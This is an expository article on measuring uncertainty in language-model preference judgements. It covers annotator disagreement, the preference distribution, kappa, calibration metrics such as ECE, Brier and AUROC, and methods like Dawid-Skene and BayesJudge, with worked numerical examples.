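# Calibration and annotator disagreement as measures of uncertainty in language models' preference judgements

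## Preference judgements, annotators and confidence

A preference judgement is a statement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better, or that the two tie. Developers of large language models collect many such judgements from people, and increasingly from other models, to train new systems and rank existing ones. People disagree about many pairs, so two quantities matter: how a population of people would divide over a pair, and how much confidence a model assigns to its own judgement.

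### One pair, compared in three ways

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They give an example from MultiPref, a pair of responses to the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" Response A has 356 words and goes through a numbered list of factors, starting with style. Response B has 53 words, and its main point is that the choice depends on personal preference. Someone who wants help choosing may well prefer A, while someone in a hurry will prefer B.

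Annotators are the people who compare such responses, either for pay or as volunteers. In MultiPref, four annotators look at each pair, pick the better response or declare a tie, and mark whether the winner is slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators instead score each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues infer the preference from the difference between the two responses' scores, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant. Developers then commonly reduce the votes on a pair to a majority label, which is the response that most of its annotators preferred.

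A judge is a language model prompted or trained to make the same comparison. It receives the question, both responses and an instruction. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has judges answer some prompts with a single letter, A or B, and others with the probability, between 0 and 1, that B is better. The probability carries more information, since 0.55 and 0.98 both become "B" when the judge can only give a letter.

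A reward model usually never compares the two responses directly. It reads the prompt with one response at a time and gives each a score, rA and rB. To turn scores into a preference, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(rA − rB) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a penalty, which for each choice is −log sigmoid(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one). The penalty is 0.36 if the preferred response scores 0.85 higher than the rejected one, and 1.21 if it scores 0.85 lower.

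The formula is convenient, but it gives each response a single score, so it assumes that if A probably beats B and B probably beats C, then A probably beats C. In a real population, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Li and colleagues avoid the assumption by having a judge predict the probability for each pair directly.

The verdicts are used in training and evaluation. In training, reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, as described in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models. In best-of-N sampling, the language model instead writes several responses and the system returns the one with the top score. Judges can supply the preference labels in place of people. This is cheaper than human annotation, though *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025)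 points out that running a strong judge still takes a good deal of computation. In evaluation, pairwise comparison has become the dominant method, according to *BayesJudge* (2026). It underlies the crowdsourced leaderboard Chatbot Arena and automated benchmarks such as MT-Bench and RewardBench.

A judge's mistakes generally do not average out over a large test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that marks single responses as correct or incorrect, accepting 90% of the correct ones and rejecting 70% of the incorrect ones. If half of the responses are correct, the judge will on average mark 60% as correct (45 points from correct responses and 15 from incorrect ones). Lee and colleagues show how to remove this bias with a sample of human labels. However, their method assumes that human annotators agree or that some rule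 has already settled their disagreements, and neither is necessarily true for the necklace pair.

### The preference distribution

When people disagree about a pair of responses, a natural measure is the share who would choose each one. For a prompt and its pair of responses, together called x, the preference distribution p*(x) is the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a stated population prefers the second response, B. If p*(x) were 0.3 for the necklaces, 30 people in 100 would choose the short answer. A pair is contested when annotators from the population substantially disagree, so that p*(x) is well away from both 0 and 1.

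Li and colleagues define p*(x) as the average, over the population, of each annotator h's personal probability of choosing B. A value of 0.5 can therefore mean that half the population firmly wants A and the other half firmly wants B, or that everybody is indifferent and chooses at random. Collecting one vote from each annotator does not distinguish these two cases.

For their main experiments, Li and colleagues took the votes from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, which they told to answer as one of seven personas. One persona favours concision and another favours depth and nuance, so these two would presumably disagree about the necklaces. The "stated population" that p*(x) describes is therefore simulated, and whether p*(x) also describes any group of people is a separate empirical question.

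We can't observe p*(x) directly, but the share of m independent annotators who vote for B is an unbiased estimate of it, with variance p*(x)(1 − p*(x))/m. If the population is evenly split, the estimate from four annotators has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 annotators. Four annotators will agree unanimously one time in eight when the population is evenly split, and about one time in four when it is split 70 to 30. A unanimous label from a small panel is therefore weak evidence that a pair is uncontested.

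### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a model outputs 0.5 for the necklace pair. Half of the population might choose each response, or the model's training data might have included too little about such questions, and nearly everybody would choose B.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the real disagreement among people about which response is better. A thousand more labels on the same pair would measure it more precisely but would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of information about what people prefer, and more labels on this pair or similar ones can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the information the model has. A system that knew which user was asking, and that this user likes short answers, could predict that user's choice much better than the population figure allows.

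The variance formula in *RewardUQ* shows how epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty combine. If a vote for B counts as 1 and a vote for A as 0, the total variance of the next vote is the epistemic part, which is the variance of the model's candidate values for p*(x), plus the aleatoric part, which is the average of p(1 − p) over those candidates.

- A model has excellent evidence that p*(x) is 0.5. The epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25.
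- A model has evidence that the population leans heavily one way but none about which way, so it gives equal weight to 0.1 and 0.9. The epistemic part is 0.16 and the aleatoric part is 0.09.

Both models output 0.5, and the total is 0.25 for each. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) makes the same point about entropy, another common measure of spread. The entropy of a judge's predicted distribution is the sum of the two components, so ranking cases by entropy mixes up ignorance with disagreement.

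Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty need different remedies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends withholding an answer (abstention) when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and training the model further or retrieving more information when it is epistemic. More labels would help on the pair where the model cannot tell 0.1 from 0.9, but would add almost nothing on the pair it already has at 0.5.

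### Agreement beyond chance

The preference distribution describes one pair. To describe how well annotators agree over a whole set of cases, researchers often report Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement flatters the annotators, since two people who answered at random would still coincide part of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed share of cases on which two annotators agree, and pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement left after chance agreement is removed from consideration. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

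Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart-rate recordings into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, so the observed agreement, po, is 0.85. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of the recordings. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. With more than two annotators, the most common approach is to average over all pairs of annotators. In weighted versions of kappa, a disagreement counts more the further apart the two ratings are.

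For preference judgements the arithmetic is often simpler. If there are no ties and each annotator picks A about half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and 75% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. But different patterns of disagreement can produce the same kappa. Two randomly drawn annotators would agree 75% of the time if half of the pairs were unanimous and the other half evenly divided, and also if every pair divided at about 85 to 15. A judge should be certain on half of the pairs in the first dataset but on none in the second.

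### Calibration, and telling right verdicts from wrong ones

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated outcomes occur. When a calibrated judge gives verdicts with confidence 0.8, 80% of them are right. Calibration is a property of a set of verdicts, not of a single verdict. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none of them (they offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey).

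The table below shows ten invented judgements. Two judges give the same verdicts and differ only in their confidence. One judge's confidence varies from case to case, while the other, the flat judge, always assigns 0.70. A verdict is "right" if it matches the majority label, a convention that becomes awkward when annotators split almost evenly.

| Pair | Verdict | Majority label | Right? | Confidence of varying judge | Confidence of flat judge |
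|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | yes | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | B | B | yes | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 3 | B | B | yes | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 4 | A | A | yes | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | B | B | yes | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 6 | A | B | no | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 7 | A | A | yes | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 8 | B | B | yes | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 9 | B | A | no | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10 | A | B | no | 0.80 | 0.70 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of cases with similar confidence, weighted by bin size. The varying judge has three bins. At 0.95 it is right three times out of three, a gap of 0.05. At 0.90 it is right two times out of three, a gap of 0.233, and at 0.80 two times out of four, a gap of 0.30. Its ECE is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.205. The flat judge has a single bin, with confidence and accuracy both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. The choice of bins affects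 the result. If we put all ten of the varying judge's verdicts into one bin, its mean confidence is 0.875 and its accuracy is 0.70, so its ECE falls to 0.175.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better. The flat judge scores (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 = 0.21. The varying judge scores 0.22, nearly all of it from the three confident mistakes. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster scores best on average by stating the true probability of each case. Repeating the overall accuracy scores worse on average when the true probabilities differ between cases.

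**AUROC** is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Here the score is the judge's confidence, and the positive and negative cases are its right and wrong verdicts. Seven right and three wrong verdicts make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The varying judge is more confident in the right verdict in 13 pairs and equally confident in both verdicts in 6, so its AUROC is (13 + 3) / 21 = 0.76. The flat judge ties on all 21, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value for guessing.

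So the flat judge is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding mistakes, while the varying judge is badly overconfident but fairly good at finding them. The two have nearly the same Brier score, which depends on both properties. Correcting one property also does not correct the other. Suppose we replace the varying judge's three confidence levels with the accuracy observed at each, so that 0.95 becomes 1.00, 0.90 becomes 0.67 and 0.80 becomes 0.50. Ten cases are far too few to justify this relabelling in practice, but here it reduces the judge's ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.17. Its AUROC stays at 0.76 because the order of the cases does not change.

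Which property one needs depends on the use. To estimate how many of the ten verdicts are wrong, one can add up the flat judge's probabilities of error and get 3, the true number, whereas the varying judge's original figures give only 1.25. The varying judge is more useful for choosing four verdicts for people to recheck. Setting aside its four least confident verdicts leaves six, of which five are right. The flat judge's confidence gives no reason to recheck any four rather than any others, and six of its verdicts picked at random would be right 70% of the time on average, the same rate as for all ten.

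## What disagreement between annotators measures

In the ten invented judgements, a verdict counted as right if it matched the majority label. On real pairs the majority is often narrow, and the votes alone do not show why. Annotators may want different things from a response, or hardly care which of the two they get. Some may have missed an error or clicked without much thought. A judge that predicts people's preferences should be unsure when tastes differ, but it should not reproduce disagreement caused by carelessness.

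### How often annotators split

Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if its annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% of the roughly 12,000 pairs do. The share with any disagreement must be higher, because the definition excludes pairs whose annotators disagreed but all had only slight preferences. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so they had to use the full set of individual annotations.

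They also report Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights, which is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The weight of a disagreement is proportional to the square of the distance between the two answers. On MultiPref's five-point scale, which runs from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", a disagreement between the two ends counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one point. These kappas mean that the weighted disagreement was 73% of what we would expect from annotators who answered independently for MultiPref, and 61% for HelpSteer2.

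HelpSteer2's lower rate of disagreement could reflect how the datasets were built, so it does not show that its prompts are less divisive. HelpSteer2 derives each preference from the gap between two separate scores, so equal scores become a tie. The panels also differ in size, and a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, HelpSteer2 had the higher rate, at 15% of pairs compared with 11% in MultiPref.

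### Why they split

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why annotators disagreed, and defined ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories the same way. The percentages below are shares of diverging pairs. Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes.

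| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | The long and short answers about gold and silver necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list against headings, in a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
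| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for readers with different backgrounds | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One response rejects physical discipline for pets and the other suggests methods | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One response declines to solve a garbled sum and the other attempts it | 4% | 4% |
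| Complying against refusing | One response helps to design a video game about overthrowing the US government and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | One response names an unsuitable algorithm for a problem in algebra | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and neither side is making a mistake when annotators disagree about it. Annotators also disagree when a prompt is underspecified, because they have to guess what the user meant by, for example, "pretend you are a PostgreSQL server". One more sentence from the user would probably lead most of them to agree. Whether a response contains an error is a question of fact, but annotators can still disagree because one noticed the mistake or minded it and another did not. More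 time or expertise should reduce this kind of disagreement.

The mix of causes depends heavily on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a dataset that Anthropic built to study harmful requests, which probably explains why disagreements about safety and refusal style are common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. The three labellers agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. More importantly, they had no category for inattention. If an annotator clicked at random on a pair whose responses differed in length, the labellers would naturally attribute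 the resulting split to "verbosity". The percentages also describe only diverging pairs, so they do not show whether differences in length or format are rarer among pairs on which annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues have shown that a reasonable ground for disagreement is usually present, which makes the "simple noise" view much less plausible, but they have not measured how much noise there is.

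### Agreeing about the responses but not about the winner

People with different tastes should be able to agree on what two responses are like and still prefer different ones. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven human raters and 23 pairs of responses. The raters said which response in each pair was better overall and which had more of two or three attributes, such as warmth or directness.

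In one prompt, a user asks whether to buy a stand mixer with a tilting head or one with a bowl that lifts. In two sentences, Response A recommends the bowl lift because it is sturdier. Response B recommends the tilting head and tells a story about getting buttercream on one's wrist. All seven raters found A more concise and B more vivid, with better storytelling. Three preferred A overall, three preferred B, and one abstained.

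On 21 of the 23 pairs, two randomly chosen raters agreed about the attributes 92.8% of the time but about the winner only 57.6% of the time. Cao and colleagues picked these 21 pairs because language models disagreed about the winner, and they curated the set to make the differences between responses easy to inspect. Both choices probably widened the gap between the two agreement rates. On the other two pairs, which were controls, the raters agreed completely about the winner and agreed on 84.7% of the attribute comparisons. The study shows that people can describe two responses the same way and still disagree about which is better, but not how often this happens on ordinary pairs.

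Cao and colleagues ran a much larger version with language models, using 21 judges, 50,013 pairs and 87 attributes. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, they found that judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes. This figure includes only the attributes on which both judges gave a clear answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped places, about 22% of the total. If "no clear answer" counts as an answer, the result reverses, and judges agree less about attributes (a kappa of 0.425) than about overall preferences (0.491). Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. Judges who chose different winners agreed only 66.0% of the time about which final answer was more correct and 64.2% of the time about which response was more factually accurate, so some of their disagreement is about facts.

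Much of the rest seems to come from stable differences in priorities. Cao and colleagues fitted weights for how much each attribute counted towards each judge's overall choices, using two halves of the data separately. The two sets of weights for the same judge had an estimated correlation of at least 0.91, while the weights of different judges had an average correlation of 0.61. Seven people and 23 pairs are too few for the same analysis of human raters, but one comparison is suggestive. The majority of the people and the majority of the judges matched on 54 of the 55 attribute comparisons, but on only 13 of the 22 pairs for which the people had a majority winner.

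### Strong and weak preferences

Votes alone do not distinguish firm disagreement from indifference, but MultiPref's labels for preference strength help a little. Annotators disagreed on 39% of its pairs. On 11% of all pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. On the remaining 28% where they disagreed, at least one side had no annotator with a significant preference.

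In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used agreement between annotators as a measure of preference strength. They sorted MultiPref's comparisons by how far the four annotators agreed, then trained a reward model to give larger score gaps to comparisons with more agreement. This raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and matched the ordinary method's result with about 30% fewer pairs. Sorting by the annotators' own labels of "slight" and "clear" preference raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Sorting by how quickly annotators answered did not help, possibly because MultiPref's annotators had several other questions to fill in at the same time.

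The number of dissenters carries information that a majority label discards, but it doesn't show that the dissenters had weak preferences. The average gap between two responses is close to zero when everyone is nearly indifferent, and also when half of the population firmly wants A and the other half firmly wants B. A reward model that learns a small gap will do well in either case.

### What a small panel can show

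Most of these figures depend on panels of three to five people. Unanimity among four annotators is weak evidence of consensus, and among three it is weaker. If 70% of a population prefers A and the other 30% prefers B, three randomly drawn annotators will all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37.

The majority label is unreliable too. If 60% of the population prefers A, a panel of five has a majority for B whenever two or fewer members choose A. The probabilities of two, one and none choosing A are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so the panel's majority differs from the population's 32% of the time.

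| Share of population preferring A | 3 annotators unanimous | 3 annotators return wrong majority | 5 annotators unanimous | 5 annotators return wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 35% | 9% | 32% |
| 70% | 37% | 22% | 17% | 16% |
| 80% | 52% | 10% | 33% | 6% |
| 90% | 73% | 3% | 59% | 1% |

Going from three annotators to five makes false unanimity much rarer but makes the majority label on a close pair only slightly more reliable. If the annotator population splits 60 to 40 on a pair, it takes about 65 annotators to bring the chance of a wrong majority below 5%.

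A developer usually has only the panel's votes but wants to know how the population would split. If half the pairs in a dataset have a population split of 95 to 5 and the other half a split of 60 to 40, panels of three will be unanimous on 86% of the near-consensus pairs and 28% of the close ones. About a quarter of the unanimous pairs will then be close ones (0.28 out of 0.86 + 0.28). The opposite error is less common, but about one in six split votes will still come from a near-consensus pair. Sorting pairs into "contested" and "uncontested" by the votes of a small panel therefore puts many of them in the wrong group, even if every annotator answers carefully and honestly.

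### Crowdworkers and experts

The preference distribution describes a stated population, so it may change if the annotators are drawn from a different one. MultiPref can be used to test this because two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts in the relevant field judged each pair. The MultiPref paper assumed no variation within each group, but *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

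With two people per group, half of the expert "majorities" are ties, which need a rule to break them. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of the pairs, depending on the rule. To avoid this problem, he looked only at the 2,885 of 10,461 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting "tie" as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, which compared the benchmark's authors with recruited experts, the groups gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparable cases and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

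These figures do not show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose that all four annotators come from one population, which splits 80 to 20 on every pair. The two experts will both choose one response and the two crowdworkers the other with probability 2 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.051. All four will agree with probability 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.411. When both groups are unanimous, they will therefore choose opposite winners 11% of the time (0.051 out of 0.462), which is more than Jha found. Shuffling the labels "expert" and "crowd" among the four annotators of each pair and counting again would give a fairer baseline, but Jha does not report one. Some better evidence for a real difference is that three language-model judges all matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Jha first attributed this to noise in the labels, then withdrew the explanation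 because the effect was smallest for the most consistent judges.

The six models that MultiPref compares ranked in the same order under expert and crowd labels, because disagreements on single pairs largely cancel in an average over thousands. The order would be less likely to stay the same on a more crowded leaderboard. Jha estimates that changing the annotators would move at least one model in a ranking of ten with probability 0.86. Averaging does not help when someone uses each pair's label separately, for example to train a reward model or to check a judge's confidence.

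### Separating ambiguous pairs from unreliable annotators

Researchers can fit a statistical model to the votes across many pairs to estimate whether a split comes from the pair or from the annotators. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced the classic method, which estimates observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. They assume that each item has one true label and that each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that this person gives each label when the truth is A and when the truth is B.

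The method usually starts from something like the majority labels. It estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their answers with the current best guesses of the labels, then recomputes the probability of each label, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and that labels A and B are equally likely before anyone votes. The reliable annotator votes for A and the other two vote for B. If A is the true label, these votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is the true label, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The method therefore gives A a probability of 80%, even though the majority voted for B.

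This method assumes that annotators make their errors independently of each other and that each annotator's error rates are the same on every item. It must also assume that annotators are right more often than not, because reversing all the true labels and all the confusion matrices would fit the votes equally well. The hardest assumption to accept for preferences is that every pair has a true label. The 80% in the example is the probability that A is the correct answer, not the share of people who prefer it. With enough annotators, that probability would approach 100% even if only 60% of the population preferred A. If most annotators like long answers, the method will also assign a high error rate to someone who consistently likes short ones, and will discount their votes.

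*BayesJudge* gives each pair of responses its own distribution over three verdicts, "A", "tie" and "B", rather than a single true label. The probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(τ) and exp(−θ), where θ measures how far the pair favours A and τ how likely a tie is. With θ = 2 and τ = 0.1, the probability of A is about 86% and that of B about 2%. With θ = 0 and τ = 1.5, a tie has 69% and each response has 15%. Every annotator draws a personal verdict from the pair's distribution and then reports it, possibly wrongly, according to their own confusion matrix. If annotators who are normally reliable disagree about a pair, the estimated distribution for that pair spreads out. If one annotator disagrees with the others on many pairs, the estimate of that person's confusion matrix changes instead.

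The model represents language-model judges differently, using a single number β for position bias. The judge sees each pair in both orders. The log-odds of A against B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. Their average, 2θ, therefore depends only on the responses, and their difference, 4β, depends only on the bias.

The annotators must still be more likely to report their verdict than any particular alternative, and their confusion matrices must not vary from pair to pair. The model also needs many votes from each annotator and a "tie" option. If 60% of people choose A when forced to choose, perhaps nobody sees a tie, or perhaps half see a tie, 30% prefer A and 20% prefer B. Both possibilities produce the same votes if the people who see a tie choose A 60% of the time, so no amount of forced-choice data can distinguish them.

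Personal taste remains a problem because the model treats an annotator's verdicts on different pairs as independent draws. It therefore cannot represent a person who prefers short answers every time, and that person's votes will again show up partly as unreliability.

Results on SummEval, a collection of human ratings of text summaries, suggest that this is a practical difficulty. The annotators were three experts and five crowdworkers. *BayesJudge* predicted the labels of one withheld annotator from the others' labels, with and without verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. With the model's verdicts, it predicted 65.3% of the experts' labels and 42.3% of the crowdworkers'. Without them, it predicted 43.7% of the experts' and 68.9% of the crowdworkers'. If both groups had been drawing from the same distribution for each pair, the extra evidence should have helped with both. The result fits better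 with two groups that applied different standards, or at least used the three labels differently, and it is stronger evidence of such a difference than the 9.2% of reversals in MultiPref.

The estimated distributions contain some information about how people split. Their entropy had a correlation of 0.40 with the entropy of the eight annotators' votes. Part of this correlation is unsurprising, since the estimates use human votes.

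### Asking the same person twice

When each annotator judges each pair only once, it is hard to tell a consistent minority taste from a mistake. Repeat judgements by the same annotator would help. *BayesJudge* acknowledges that a rater may label the same item differently at different times, citing Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), but its model does not include repeat judgements.

Even a low rate of annotator error could produce many split votes. Suppose that everybody prefers A on every pair, but each annotator independently gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A panel of four would then be unanimous on only 66% of the pairs (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴), and the other 34% would have split votes even though the annotators all have the same preferences. This example is not an estimate of how much of MultiPref's 39% disagreement rate came from slips, but slips could account for a large part of a rate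 that size.

If some annotators judge the same pairs again, we can compare how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. Call these rates s and b. Assume that there are no ties, that each person has a stable preference on each pair, and that slips are independent and equally common for everyone. Two people with the same underlying preference will agree at rate s, just as one person does with themselves, and two people with opposite preferences will agree at rate 1 − s. The share t of cases in which two people have the same underlying preference is then:

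t = (b − (1 − s)) / (2s − 1)

For example, if annotators agree with themselves 85% of the time and with each other 70% of the time, t is 0.55 / 0.70 = 0.79. Two annotators disagree on 30% of pairs, but their underlying preferences differ on only 21%. If annotators agreed with themselves only 70% of the time, t would be 1, and slips would account for all of the disagreement.

Neither MultiPref nor HelpSteer2 allows this calculation, because both collected their votes on a pair from different people. A study designed for it would need a delay between the two rounds, since annotators who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. It should also keep the tie option and the strength labels. Someone who chooses A in the first round and B in the second may have been careless, but may also find the two responses equally good, in which case the change accurately reflects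 their view.

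## How to score confidence when annotators disagree

How confident a judge should be depends on what confidence is meant to measure, even when the judge has exact information about how people divide over a pair. Suppose that 70% of a population prefers A, and a judge that is given this figure picks A. Its confidence should be 1 if confidence means the chance that the verdict matches the population's majority, but 0.7 if it means the share of people who agree with the verdict.

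If the majority label comes from a small panel, the chance of a match lies between these figures. It is 84% for five annotators and 78% for three. With a single annotator, the two targets are the same because the label is one person's vote.

A judge that knows p*(x) can calculate its chance of matching a panel of any size, but that chance alone doesn't determine p*(x). A judge might be 84% sure of a panel's label because the population splits 70 to 30, or because everyone else knows a fact that the judge is only 84% sure of.

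### Why ECE penalises a perfect prediction

ECE compares confidence with accuracy, and developers usually measure accuracy against the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this comparison goes wrong when people genuinely disagree. They require that a model which predicts exactly how people divide on every item, which they call the oracle, count as perfectly calibrated. The oracle always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 1. Its confidence is the share of people who chose that label, which is below 1 whenever anyone dissents. Its ECE is therefore the average share of dissenters instead of 0.

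If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, the oracle always matches the majority with confidence 0.7, so its ECE is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. To reach an ECE of 0, it would have to state confidence 1.0 on every pair, which would wrongly predict the preferences of 30 in 100 people.

The penalty grows with the number of annotators who label each pair. Suppose 70% of the population prefers one response, and a judge reports 70% confidence in it. If each label is the majority vote of five annotators, the judge will match 84% of the labels, and its ECE will be 0.14. With one annotator per pair, its ECE will be 0.

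### Measuring distance from the human split

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the annotators' vote shares on each item, and offer three measures:

- The entropy calibration error is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the vote shares. A negative value means that the model is more certain than people are.
- The ranking calibration score is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the annotators do, from most to least popular.
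- The distribution calibration error is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them.

For a pair of responses without ties, the distribution error is |q − p*(x)|, where q is the judge's stated probability that people prefer B and p*(x) is the true share who do. If the judge states 0.3 and the true share is 0.7, the distribution error is 0.4. The entropy error is 0 because a 30 to 70 split is as uneven as a 70 to 30 split. The entropy error therefore cannot be used alone. With two options, the ranking score is the same as accuracy against the majority, so it adds little for preference judgements.

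Baan and colleagues tested their argument on ChaosNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. ChaosNLI has 100 votes on each of 4,645 items, which its creators selected because at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed on them. In one item, the text describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, and the statement is that the woman is sewing. The votes were 35 for "follows", 34 for "contradicts" and 31 for "neither".

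They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, for the task and tested it on about 1,500 of the items. They also applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, in this case 2, before converting them into probabilities. Dividing by 2 makes the probabilities more even but leaves their order unchanged. The oracle's predictions were the vote shares themselves.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
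|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking calibration score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

ECE ranks the oracle last and the scaled RoBERTa first. Scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by more than three quarters but barely changed its distance from the human votes. Baan and colleagues also chose the scaling constant on the test items, which favours scaling.

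The distance changed so little because scaling made the worst errors on individual items rarer but also reduced the number of items on which RoBERTa matched the annotators almost exactly. On average, RoBERTa's entropy went from 0.26 below the annotators' to 0.12 above it. Scaling by a single constant makes the model less certain on every item, including those where people were certain too.

### Scoring against single votes

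Baan and colleagues' distribution error is 0, its lowest possible value, when a judge states the true split between annotators. But we usually have only votes, and when we score a judge against a single vote, it can get a lower expected error by stating something other than the true probability. The distribution error is therefore not a proper scoring rule in that case, although Baan and colleagues claim that it is one, like the Brier score.

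Suppose again that 70% of people prefer A, and let r be the judge's stated probability of A. The absolute distance between r and a person's vote is 1 − r if they choose A and r if they choose B. The expected distance is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, which is smallest at r = 1, so the judge scores best by predicting that everyone prefers A. The Brier score squares the distances, and its expected value is lowest at the true share, r = 0.7.

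| Stated probability of A | Expected absolute distance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Small panels do not fully solve the problem. If 90% of a population prefers A, most panels of three will choose A unanimously. A judge that states a confidence of 1.0 will then have an expected absolute distance of 0.10 from the panel's vote share, while one that states the true 0.9 will have 0.15.

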